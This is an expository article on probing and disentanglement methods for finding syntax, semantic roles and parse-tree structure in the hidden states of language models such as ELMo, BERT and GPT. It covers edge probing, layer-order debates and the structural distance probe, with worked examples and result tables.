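# Probing and disentanglement: finding linguistic structure in neural text representations

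## Hidden states, parse trees and grammatical roles

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. It represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The training text doesn't mark which word is the subject of a sentence or which phrase belongs to which, but researchers have found much of this structure in the vectors using two families of methods, probing and disentanglement. Probing trains a small model to predict a linguistic property from the vectors of an existing network, whose weights stay fixed. Disentanglement trains the representation itself so that separate parts of each vector carry separate kinds of information.

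Most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2022, but they rely on a few much older ideas from linguistics and machine learning.

### One vector per token per layer

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. Each layer in a stack then computes a new vector for every token by combining its vector from the layer below with information from other positions. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The smaller version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each vector has 768 numbers. An eleven-word sentence with one token per word therefore yields 132 hidden states, or about 100,000 numbers.

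Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each vocabulary item v one fixed vector, f(v) = h, whatever sentence it appears in. A contextual model is a function of the whole text, f(w₁, …, wₙ) = (h₁, …, hₙ), so the same word gets a different vector in each sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors span several parts of speech and tend to relate to sport, including "game", "players" and "football". Among contextual vectors, "play" in a sentence about baseball is close to "play" in another sentence about fielding, and "play" in a sentence about Broadway is close to "play" in another sentence about theatre.

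To estimate how much of a hidden state comes from the context, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how well a single fixed vector could stand in for all the contextual vectors of a word. In every layer of the three models tested, this vector explained on average less than 5% of their variance. Two occurrences of one word still have more similar vectors than two different words do, so a probe can exploit word identity.

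Those three models recur throughout the literature:

- ELMo, the model of Peters and colleagues, joins two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. One predicts each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it.
- BERT is a transformer, a network in which every position can draw directly on other positions through a weighting mechanism called attention. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens, hiding most of those, and having the network predict the originals from the context on both sides.
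- GPT-style models are transformers that predict the next token from the tokens to its left only. Most current text generators share this design.

The direction of attention affects where a model can encode syntactic relations. In a GPT-style model, the vector for a subject cannot draw on a verb that comes later, so any information connecting the two must be in the vector for the verb or a later word. In BERT, which attends in both directions, it could be in the vector for either word.

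### The dependency tree

Syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences, and one common way to write it down is a dependency tree. Every word except one, the root, attaches to exactly one other word, its head, and the attached word is the head's dependent. Each link carries a label for the relation. The sentence below comes from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt's 2019 blog post on finding such trees in ELMo and BERT: *The chef who ran to the store was out of food.*

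| Word | Head | Relation to the head | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | chef | determiner | 2 |
| chef | was | subject | 1 |
| who | ran | subject (of the relative clause) | 3 |
| ran | chef | relative clause | 2 |
| to | ran | preposition | 3 |
| the | store | determiner | 5 |
| store | to | object of the preposition | 4 |
| was | none | root | 0 |
| out | was | preposition | 1 |
| of | out | preposition | 2 |
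| food | of | object of the preposition | 3 |

The depth of a word is the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them. Five words separate "chef" from "was" in the sentence, but the two are only one link apart in the tree. "Store" and "was" are adjacent in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, because the path between them goes through "to", "ran" and "chef". A reader who relied on word order alone could see "the store was out of food" and conclude that the store had run out.

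Distances and depths together determine the whole unlabelled tree. Linking every pair of words at distance 1 gives the undirected tree, and the deeper word in each linked pair is the dependent. This makes it possible to look for a tree, a discrete object, in a space of continuous vectors, as Hewitt and Manning (2019) did with their structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*.

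Hewitt's post offers a plausible reason why a network that only predicts words would encode syntax. Suppose a story opens with "The chef who went to the store was out of food." The next sentence is much more likely to say that the chef stocked up and returned to the restaurant than that the chef found no food there and tried another store. Connecting "was" to "chef" rather than "store" helps a network predict this. The argument doesn't establish that a given network encodes syntax, since cruder cues may often predict the next word nearly as well.

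### Grammatical roles and semantic roles

The label on a link names a grammatical role, the function a phrase has in its clause, such as subject or direct object. A semantic role is the part a participant plays in the event, such as agent (the one acting) or patient (the one acted on). Peters and colleagues describe semantic role labelling as answering "Who did what to whom". In *The dog chased the cat*, the dog is both subject and agent. In *The cat was chased by the dog*, the dog is still the agent, but the subject is now the cat, which is the patient.

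Passives are uncommon in ordinary English. A subject is usually an agent, usually comes before the verb, and often refers to something alive. A probe that scores well on subjects may therefore have learned any of these properties, and a test set with few passives will not show which.

Languages also mark grammatical roles in different ways. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) distinguish abstract syntactic structure from what they call coding properties, which are the word order, function words and inflections that partly express it. They compare the English *the dog chased the cat from the room* with the Finnish *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*, which has much the same structure. English identifies subject and object mainly by their position relative to the verb, whereas Finnish uses case endings and leaves word order largely free. Even in English, the coding properties don't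 fully determine the structure, because "from the room" could in principle describe the cat. A network might therefore track word order very well without representing the structure that word order expresses.

### Treebanks

To train or score a probe, researchers need a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their correct trees. For English, the usual source is the Penn Treebank, especially its Wall Street Journal portion, which dates from the early 1990s. Its annotators marked nested phrases, so researchers who want dependency trees convert the phrase annotations using rules.

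For other languages, the main source is Universal Dependencies, an open project with more than 600 contributors that applies one set of annotation guidelines across languages. The project's page *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. Universal Dependencies (2026) published the next release in May, with about 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words. The treebanks vary a good deal in quality and size. Annotators built some by hand, and software converted others from older schemes.

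A treebank's trees are correct relative to a convention. The tree in the table above makes "was" the root, but Universal Dependencies avoids making a copula the head where it can. Under its guideline on copulas (*cop*), the head of *Bill is from California* is "California", and "is" depends on it. By the same rule, "food" would head the main clause of the chef sentence, and "chef" and "was" would be two links apart instead of one. Kulmizev and Nivre add that conversions between frameworks are usually heuristic and lose information. So when a probe disagrees with a treebank, the network may have missed the structure, or it may encode a different but defensible analysis.

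The labels can also make distinctions that a simpler scheme would miss. Universal Dependencies labels "I" in *I was given a horse* as a passive subject, distinct from an ordinary one, so a researcher can find sentences in which the subject is not the agent.

### Agreement and minimal pairs

The standard behavioural test of syntax, subject-verb agreement, needs no access to hidden states. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, even when other nouns come between them, as in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*. Linguists call an intervening noun of the opposite number, such as *cabinet*, an attractor. A rule like "agree with the nearest noun" would wrongly produce *is* here. Choosing the correct form requires finding the subject, which is one link from its verb in the parse tree however many words separate them.

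The test takes the form of a minimal pair: two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is grammatical. The researcher checks whether the model satisfies

P(are | the keys to the cabinet) > P(is | the keys to the cabinet)

and repeats the check with *the key to the cabinets*, where the inequality should flip. Without the second check, a model that always preferred "are" would pass.

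Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, applied this test to modern networks, using about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, specifically to predict the number of the upcoming verb, and it erred in only 0.83% of cases. But a baseline given only the nouns erred in under 5%, so roughly 95% of naturally occurring cases need no syntax. The gap was much wider in sentences with four attractors, where the full network erred 17.6% of the time and the noun-only baselines up to 84%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did far worse than the full network, falling below chance on the hardest sentences. Even a language model that was very large for its day was wrong 28.5% of the time with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was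 not a sufficient training signal.

Larger models soon weakened that conclusion. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, extended minimal pairs to 67 sets of 1,000, covering twelve grammatical phenomena. GPT-2, trained only on next-word prediction, chose the right sentence in 89.0% of subject-verb agreement pairs, against 90.9% for individual human judges. Across all twelve phenomena, it scored 81.5% and the humans 88.6%. The pairs come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had argued that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. The lack of variety is harder to answer, since a model could do well on a few sentence shapes and fail on others.

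A model may also have simply stored which nouns occur with which verbs. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested this by adding two new nouns to Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, and training only the vectors for those words. In one condition, the captions were identical for both words, and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. The model then chose the right verb more often than chance with zero to three attractors. It did worse than with real nouns, and worse as the number of attractors grew, but stored noun-verb pairings cannot explain why it beat chance.

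The errors that remain are hard to interpret. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that they may point to specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule. But people also make attraction errors, in speech and in reading, and nobody concludes from this that they lack syntax. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that current models reliably predict the human effect in phrases like "the key to the cabinets". With a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability) of the ungrammatical plural verb by about 2.4 bits, making that verb roughly five times as probable.

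### From a readable property to a used one

Behavioural tests treat the model as a black box. If it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when the subject is "keys", its internal states must carry some information about the subject, but the test doesn't show how that information is represented or whether the representation resembles a tree. Probing examines the hidden states directly, but it can detect a property that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Concluding from a probe's score that a model uses syntax therefore requires four claims to hold, and each needs its own evidence.

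1. The structure is decodable: some probe predicts it from the hidden states better than a suitable baseline. The baseline is essential. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes, probes recover a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights.
2. The probe did not supply the structure. A probe has training data of its own, and could memorise that "chef" is usually a noun or often a subject.
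3. What the probe reads is syntax and not a correlate of it, such as word order, closeness in the sentence, or the tendency of subjects to be agents.
4. The model uses the structure: changing how the hidden states encode it changes the output in the way the structure predicts. If "keys" is plural in the vectors and an experimenter makes it singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is".

When a probe could predict a linguistic property from a model's vectors, much early work concluded that the model used that property. Belinkov argues that this doesn't follow, because researchers train the model first, on its own task, and then train the probe separately on the vectors the model produces. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show what the model does with those vectors.

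## Predicting linguistic labels from hidden states

A probing experiment begins after the network has finished training. The researcher runs annotated sentences through it, stores the hidden states, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the annotations from them. Write f for the network and h for the hidden state that f computes for some token at some layer. If y is the token's correct label, say "noun", then the probe is a function

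g: h ↦ ŷ

and training adjusts g on many pairs (h, y) so that the prediction ŷ matches y as often as possible. The weights of f stay frozen, so training g can't add anything to the hidden states. The probe's score comes from held-out sentences, which played no part in its training.

The simplest probe is linear. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, it computes Wh + b from the hidden state h, learning only the matrix W and the vector b. The result contains one score per possible label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. For BERT's 768-number vectors and a set of 48 part-of-speech tags, the probe has 36,912 parameters. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more layers between h and the label, and can detect patterns that no weighted sum of the numbers in h would reveal.

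### What "decodable" claims

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a comparison. The simplest baseline is to always guess the most common label, which already does well when one label dominates. A stricter baseline is the same probe trained on fixed word vectors. It shows how well the words alone predict the labels, since a word like "chef" is a noun in almost any sentence. Another baseline is the same probe trained on the hidden states of a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about language, but it still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can use the mixture. Some researchers also compare the probe's score with a ceiling, such as human accuracy or the score of a model built specifically for the task.

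Whether a property counts as decodable therefore depends on the baseline, as well as on the layer, type of probe, dataset and annotation scheme.

Decodability is a weaker claim than it sounds. If a probe can tell from the hidden state of "keys" that the noun is plural, then number is decodable. Calling number easy to read is a stronger claim, because it means that a simple probe is enough. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly separates the presence of information from its linear decodability. Saying that the vector represents number is a stronger claim still, because the vector might only identify the word "keys", and the probe might have learned from its training data which words are plural. None of these claims implies that the model uses number when it chooses between "are" and "is".

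Early papers often did not clearly distinguish these claims. Belinkov found that they referred to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations, often without defining the terms. Some recent work is stricter. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports the accuracy of both linear and MLP probes, treats it only as a measure of decodability, and makes no causal claims.

### The first probing studies

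Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted linguistic properties from fixed word vectors. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied it to the hidden states of a recurrent translation network. Unlike older translation systems, the network had no explicit syntactic components, so they asked what syntax it had learned.

Much of the next work probed single vectors that represent whole sentences. Adi and colleagues (2017) tested whether a probe could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector. Conneau and colleagues (2018) added properties such as tree depth and tense, and compared their results with those from random networks and from people. Because a sentence vector pools information from every word, a successful probe does not show which words the information came from.

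Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) called their probes diagnostic classifiers and applied them to recurrent and recursive networks. They reasoned that if a network computes or keeps track of some information, a classifier should be able to extract it from the network's internal states. They preferred linear classifiers because a more complex one might infer features that the network does not use. But they also took a classifier's success as evidence of how the network did its task, which is a stronger claim than that the information can be decoded.

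### Edge probing

By 2018 researchers were probing for many properties with different classifiers and datasets, which made results hard to compare. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced a single format called edge probing. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two marked spans of tokens, and a label for the span or for the relation between the two spans.

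| Task | Sentence | Marked spans | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | … it is a global brand | brand | noun |
| Dependency | Atmosphere is always fun | Atmosphere; fun | subject |
| Semantic role | Mary pushed John | pushed; Mary | agent |
| Coreference | The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand | Disney; it | same entity |

The researchers supply the correct spans, so the task is much easier than parsing. A dependency probe is given the head word and only has to classify the relation.

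Spans vary in length, but a classifier needs an input of fixed size. The probe gets one in these steps:

1. It maps each token vector eᵢ in the span to 256 numbers, eᵢ′ = Aeᵢ + b, with a separate A and b for each of the two spans.
2. It computes a score zᵢ = w·eᵢ′ for each token and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
3. It represents the span by the weighted sum r = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ′.
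4. It joins the vectors for the two spans and passes them through a two-layer MLP, which gives a separate probability for each label.

All the sums run over tokens inside the span, so the probe receives no vectors from the rest of the sentence. If it receives only the vectors for "dog" and "chased", any information it uses about who did the chasing must come from those vectors.

Tenney and colleagues compared four families of models: ELMo, BERT, the original GPT and CoVe, whose vectors come from a translation network. As a lexical baseline, they trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. Scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The first three columns of numbers below are for ELMo, and the last gives the gain over the lexical baseline for the larger, 24-layer version of BERT.

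| Task | Word vectors only | With context | Gain | Gain, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Phrase type | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 18.0 |
| Dependency relation | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Named-entity type | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles, core | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Semantic roles, non-core | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 15.7 |
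| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles (first dataset) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Relation between entities | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 26.2 |

The scores alone would be misleading, because some labels are easy to predict without context. Named entities have one of the highest scores, but word vectors without context reach 92.0, because "Disney" is usually a company. Core semantic roles, such as agent and patient, gain a lot from context, because one cannot tell from the words "dog" and "chased" alone who chased whom. Non-core roles, such as purpose or cause, start from about the same baseline and gain less than half as much. Core roles are closely tied to syntax, and Tenney and colleagues thought this explained most of the improvement in semantic role labelling.

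Tenney and colleagues concluded that context improved the vectors mainly on syntactic tasks and much less on semantic ones. This describes ELMo better than BERT-large, whose gain on ordinary coreference, 15.7 points, is slightly larger than its gain on dependency relations. The proto-role task, which asks for properties such as whether a participant was aware of the event, fits the conclusion. Relation classification is meant to require semantic reasoning and shows the largest gain of all, but much of that gain seems to come from knowing which words are in the sentence. For example, the word "caused" anywhere in a sentence is a strong hint that the relation is cause and effect. When they gave the lexical baseline an unordered list of the sentence's words, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain.

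Two further baselines show where the improvements come from. With random weights above the word vectors, ELMo still beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full gain. The other baseline gave the probe the fixed vectors of neighbouring words. Averaged over tasks, one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap to ELMo. Two on each side closed 79%, and matched ELMo at naming phrase types. Most of the information these tasks require is therefore in nearby words, much as most naturally occurring agreement cases need no syntax.

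The baselines with access to neighbouring words became much less accurate at labelling the relation between a word and its head when the two were far apart. ELMo's F1 fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight tokens between them, so its vectors carry information over longer distances.

### From part of speech to coreference

Edge probing also hinted at which layers hold the information. For BERT and GPT, a learned mixture of all the layers scored 1 to 3 points higher on average than the top layer joined to the word vectors, so the middle layers must hold information that is harder to read from the top layer. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) had already reported a progression with depth, from word forms through local syntax to longer-range relations such as coreference.

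Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) set out to measure that progression in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The classical pipeline is the older way of building language software, in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next used those tags to parse the sentence, and later programs found names, semantic roles and coreferring phrases.

Their first measure uses the learned mixture. For each task τ, the probe receives a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all layers,

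hτ = γτ Σℓ sτ(ℓ) h(ℓ)

where the mixing weights sτ(ℓ) are positive and sum to 1, and γτ scales the result. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights:

Eₛ[ℓ] = Σℓ ℓ · sτ(ℓ)

It summarises which layers a probe draws on when it can draw on all of them.

The second measure adds layers one at a time. The researchers train a separate probe P(ℓ) for each ℓ, which can see layer 0 (the word vectors) up to layer ℓ but nothing higher. The improvement from adding layer ℓ is

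Δ(ℓ) = Score(P(ℓ)) − Score(P(ℓ−1))

and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by improvement:

E_Δ[ℓ] = Σℓ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σℓ Δ(ℓ), for ℓ = 1, …, L

Suppose a three-layer network had a cumulative score of 80 with the word vectors alone, then 88, 92 and 94 as each layer was added. The improvements would be 8, 4 and 2, and the expected layer would be (1×8 + 2×4 + 3×2)/14, or about 1.6. The initial 80 does not enter the calculation, so the measure reflects only what the layers add to the word vectors.

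Across BERT's layers, linguistic labels became predictable in roughly the order of the traditional NLP pipeline: part of speech first, then syntactic structure, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes' semantic role label for "toronto" was stable by layer 2 or 3, but their entity label changed from a place to an organisation in layers 3 to 7. Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret such cases as early decisions revised using higher-level information. But a change in a probe's label does not establish that BERT made or revised any decision.

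The broad trend appeared in other languages too. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT on Dutch tasks. It found that even part-of-speech information was spread over different parts of the network, and suggested that the pipeline might be less neat than it seemed.

### Does the order belong to the tasks?

Deciding which noun a pronoun refers to may require connecting words twenty tokens apart, while a person's name is usually two or three tokens long. If a network needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will appear in later layers than name recognition, whether or not semantics comes after syntax.

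In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its first span to the end of its last. They reproduced the original results for seven tasks, then recalculated the expected layer for examples of different context lengths. The expected layers for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

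Slobodkin and colleagues found that dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities at every range of context lengths. But when they compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with names spanning three to five, dependencies had the higher expected layer. A dataset with mostly long dependencies and short names would therefore rank dependencies higher, even though they rank lower when the lengths match.

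One remedy is to force both tasks to have the same mix of lengths. If E(c, t) is the expected layer of task t at context length c, the adjusted difference between tasks t₁ and t₂ is

Σ_c [E(c, t₂) − E(c, t₁)] · P(c | t₁)

which weights each length by how often it occurs in the data for t₁. In one comparison this made the gap between two tasks more than 50 times larger, in another it shrank the gap by 86%, and for some pairs it reversed the order.

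Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task. No choice of lengths would produce most of the 5,040 possible rankings. The result undermines any exact ranking, and with it the inference from layer order to a pipeline, but there may still be real differences between some pairs of tasks.

### Different labels, different layers

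The annotation scheme can also change the layer at which a result appears. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) probes multilingual BERT for semantic roles under three schemes that label the same English sentences. PropBank uses numbered roles and stays close to syntax. VerbNet has about 30 roles, such as Agent and Instrument, which verbs share. FrameNet defines roles for particular kinds of situation, such as Buyer and Seller. In these data, the English probes chose among 5 labels for PropBank, 23 for VerbNet and 189 for FrameNet.

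Their probe was simpler than the original, mapping vectors to labels without an MLP, and it learned separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, the probes for all three schemes drew mostly on the layers that a dependency probe used. For the verb, the English PropBank probe also drew on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes favoured lower layers, which carry information about word identity. VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings, so their probes benefit from information about the exact verb. FrameNet is the most meaning-driven of the three schemes, yet its probe relied on earlier layers for the verb than PropBank's did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the layers simply progressed from syntax to semantics.

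Even knowing the name of an annotation scheme isn't enough to predict how its probe will behave. The German PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the German annotations, which other researchers had converted from a FrameNet corpus.

They also probed for proto-role properties one at a time. The probes that used the same layers as syntax were mostly for agent-like properties, such as volition (acting on purpose). These properties also tend strongly to belong to subjects, so a probe for volition may partly be detecting subjects.

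Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found the general trend, with basic word-level tasks in early layers and sentence-level inference in late ones. However, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the claimed separation lacked conclusive support. They found stronger regularities by looking at token position, training round and random seed than by looking at layer depth alone.

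The idea has nevertheless carried over to newer models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the emerging consensus that syntax comes before semantics in large language models, and partially confirms it with geometric methods. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) finds a similar pattern in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama, where early layers separate function words such as "the" from content words. This is weak evidence for early syntax, since a list of function words would separate them just as well. Researchers also still use the mixing weights. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) trains probes on a learned mixture of layers in LLaMA 3 models, and on single layers. A more direct way to find where a network needs a property is to remove it from one layer at a time and measure how much worse word prediction gets.

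### When a probe fails

Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the network did not represent the information. But Adi and colleagues noted that the information might be present in a form unsuited to the vector's likely uses. In their 2026 review, *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara also allow that a probe may fail either because the information is absent or because that probe cannot access it.

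When a linear probe fails to predict a linguistic property, the hidden states may still encode it in a way the probe is too simple to recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that a non-linear probe recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

A probe may also fail because it has too little training data. The Winograd task has only about 1,000 training examples, and ELMo scored slightly below its lexical baseline on it. The margin of error is about 3 points, so we can't tell from this result whether the network lacks the information or the probe never learned to find it. A failure is more informative when the same probe, with the same amount of data, succeeds at another layer or on another model, because it then shows that the information is harder to read where the probe failed.

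A network's architecture sometimes makes a label impossible to predict from a particular hidden state. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so it computes identical vectors for "The dog" in *The dog chased the cat* and *The dog was chased by the cat*. The dog is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second, but no probe can distinguish these roles from the hidden state of "dog". A probe on "chased" could, because by then the model has processed "was" in the second sentence.

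## Syntax trees as distances between word vectors

An edge probe tests one link at a time, between two words the researcher chooses. High accuracy does not show that the hidden states encode how all the words of a sentence fit together. Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe to test for the whole tree at once, by measuring whether distances between word vectors match the distances in the tree.

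### The distance probe

A hidden state carries much besides syntax, including the word's meaning and position, so the distance between two full vectors is unlikely to match the distance between the words in a syntax tree. Hewitt and Manning hypothesised that a linear map B, the same for every sentence, projects the vectors onto a part of the space where the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree.

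For hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, the predicted distance is

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by the matrix B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. If B has k rows, it reduces each hidden state to k numbers, so the whole tree has to fit into k dimensions. The entries of B are the probe's only parameters.

Training looks for the B that minimises

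Σℓ (1/|sℓ|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the true number of links between two words. In the chef sentence it is 1 for "chef" and "was" and 4 for "store" and "was". If their squared distances under B were 1.5 and 3.5, each pair would contribute an error of 0.5. The inner sum covers every pair of words in sentence sℓ, including pairs with no direct link. A sentence of 30 words has nine times as many pairs as a sentence of 10, so dividing by the squared sentence length |sℓ|² keeps long sentences from dominating. The outer sum runs over the training sentences.

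Fitting distances also avoids some disputes about annotation. For example, linguists disagree about whether a preposition or its noun heads a phrase. Changing the head alters some distances but leaves the overall shape of the tree roughly the same.

### From distances to a parse

To turn predicted distances into a syntax tree, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Linking the pairs at distance 1 won't work because predicted distances are rarely whole numbers. Prim's algorithm finds the minimum spanning tree by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it.

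This procedure returns a tree for any set of distances, including random ones. The evidence comes from comparing it with the treebank. Hewitt and Manning used two scores:

- The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contains. The chef sentence has ten links, so a tree with eight of them would score 80.
- The distance correlation is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances, which compares their rankings. It takes in words that are far apart in the tree, which UUAS ignores.

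Distances don't show which end of a link is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe with its own matrix C, so that the squared length ‖Chᵢ‖² approximates the depth of word i. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues combined the two probes to produce directed trees. They gave shorter links higher scores, ruled out any link whose head was deeper than its dependent, and chose the directed tree with the highest total score.

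### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones, but did not explain why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*.

In *Dogs often chase cats*, the other three words all depend on "chase". Each dependent is one link from "chase" and two links from the other dependents. If ordinary distances between word vectors had to match these numbers, "chase" would be 1 from "dogs" and 1 from "cats", with "dogs" and "cats" 2 apart, so it would have to lie exactly halfway between them. It would also have to lie halfway between "dogs" and "often". But then "cats" and "often" would occupy the same point, when they should be 2 apart, and adding dimensions doesn't help. The only trees that fit are chains, in which no word has more than two neighbours.

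Squared distances avoid the problem. In one construction, the root is at the origin and every other word is one unit from its head, with the links between words and their heads all at right angles to one another.

| Word | Coordinates | Squared distance from "dogs" | Links from "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| dogs | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| often | (0, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
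| cats | (0, 0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The squared distances between the remaining pairs also equal their path lengths in the tree. We can extend "cats" to "big cats" by adding a fourth coordinate, which is 0 for the existing words, and placing "big" at (0, 0, 1, 1). Its squared distance from "dogs", now at (1, 0, 0, 0), is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, which matches the three links on the path from "dogs" through "chase" and "cats" to "big".

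A path of m links is m unit steps at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. The squared length of each word's vector equals the word's depth, because the root is at the origin. A single arrangement could therefore satisfy both the distance probe and the depth probe.

A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions for an exact fit. An approximate fit is easier. Placing each word in a random direction from its head would make the squared distances roughly correct, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Coenen and colleagues also proved that if distances are raised to any power below 2 instead of squared, some trees have no exact fit. Powers above 2 work for every tree, but they knew of no construction as simple as the one for squared distances.

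The construction shows that vectors can encode a tree this way, but it doesn't show that a trained network does. In the sixteenth layer of BERT-large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, whereas every link in the ideal arrangement has length 1.

### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank. They compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines, shown in the first four rows of the table.

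| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Roots found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
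| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Almost half of all links join neighbouring words, so a UUAS of 50 is weak evidence of syntax. The random recurrent layer is the fairest comparison because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer and starts from the same word vectors. Most of the trees recovered from it were chains of neighbouring words with small changes. Training raised UUAS from 59.8 to 77.0, and this gain is better evidence of learned syntax than the final score. The best layers were in the middle of the network or somewhat above it, at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large.

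The distances may also help explain subject-verb agreement, since a subject is only one link from its verb in the syntax tree. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt looked at BERT-large's predicted distances for four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted trees contained errors that a parser would never make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close. They stayed close even when he changed the verb to the ungrammatical plural, so the probe wasn't just pairing words of the same number. Hewitt presents these examples as illustrations, not as a systematic test.

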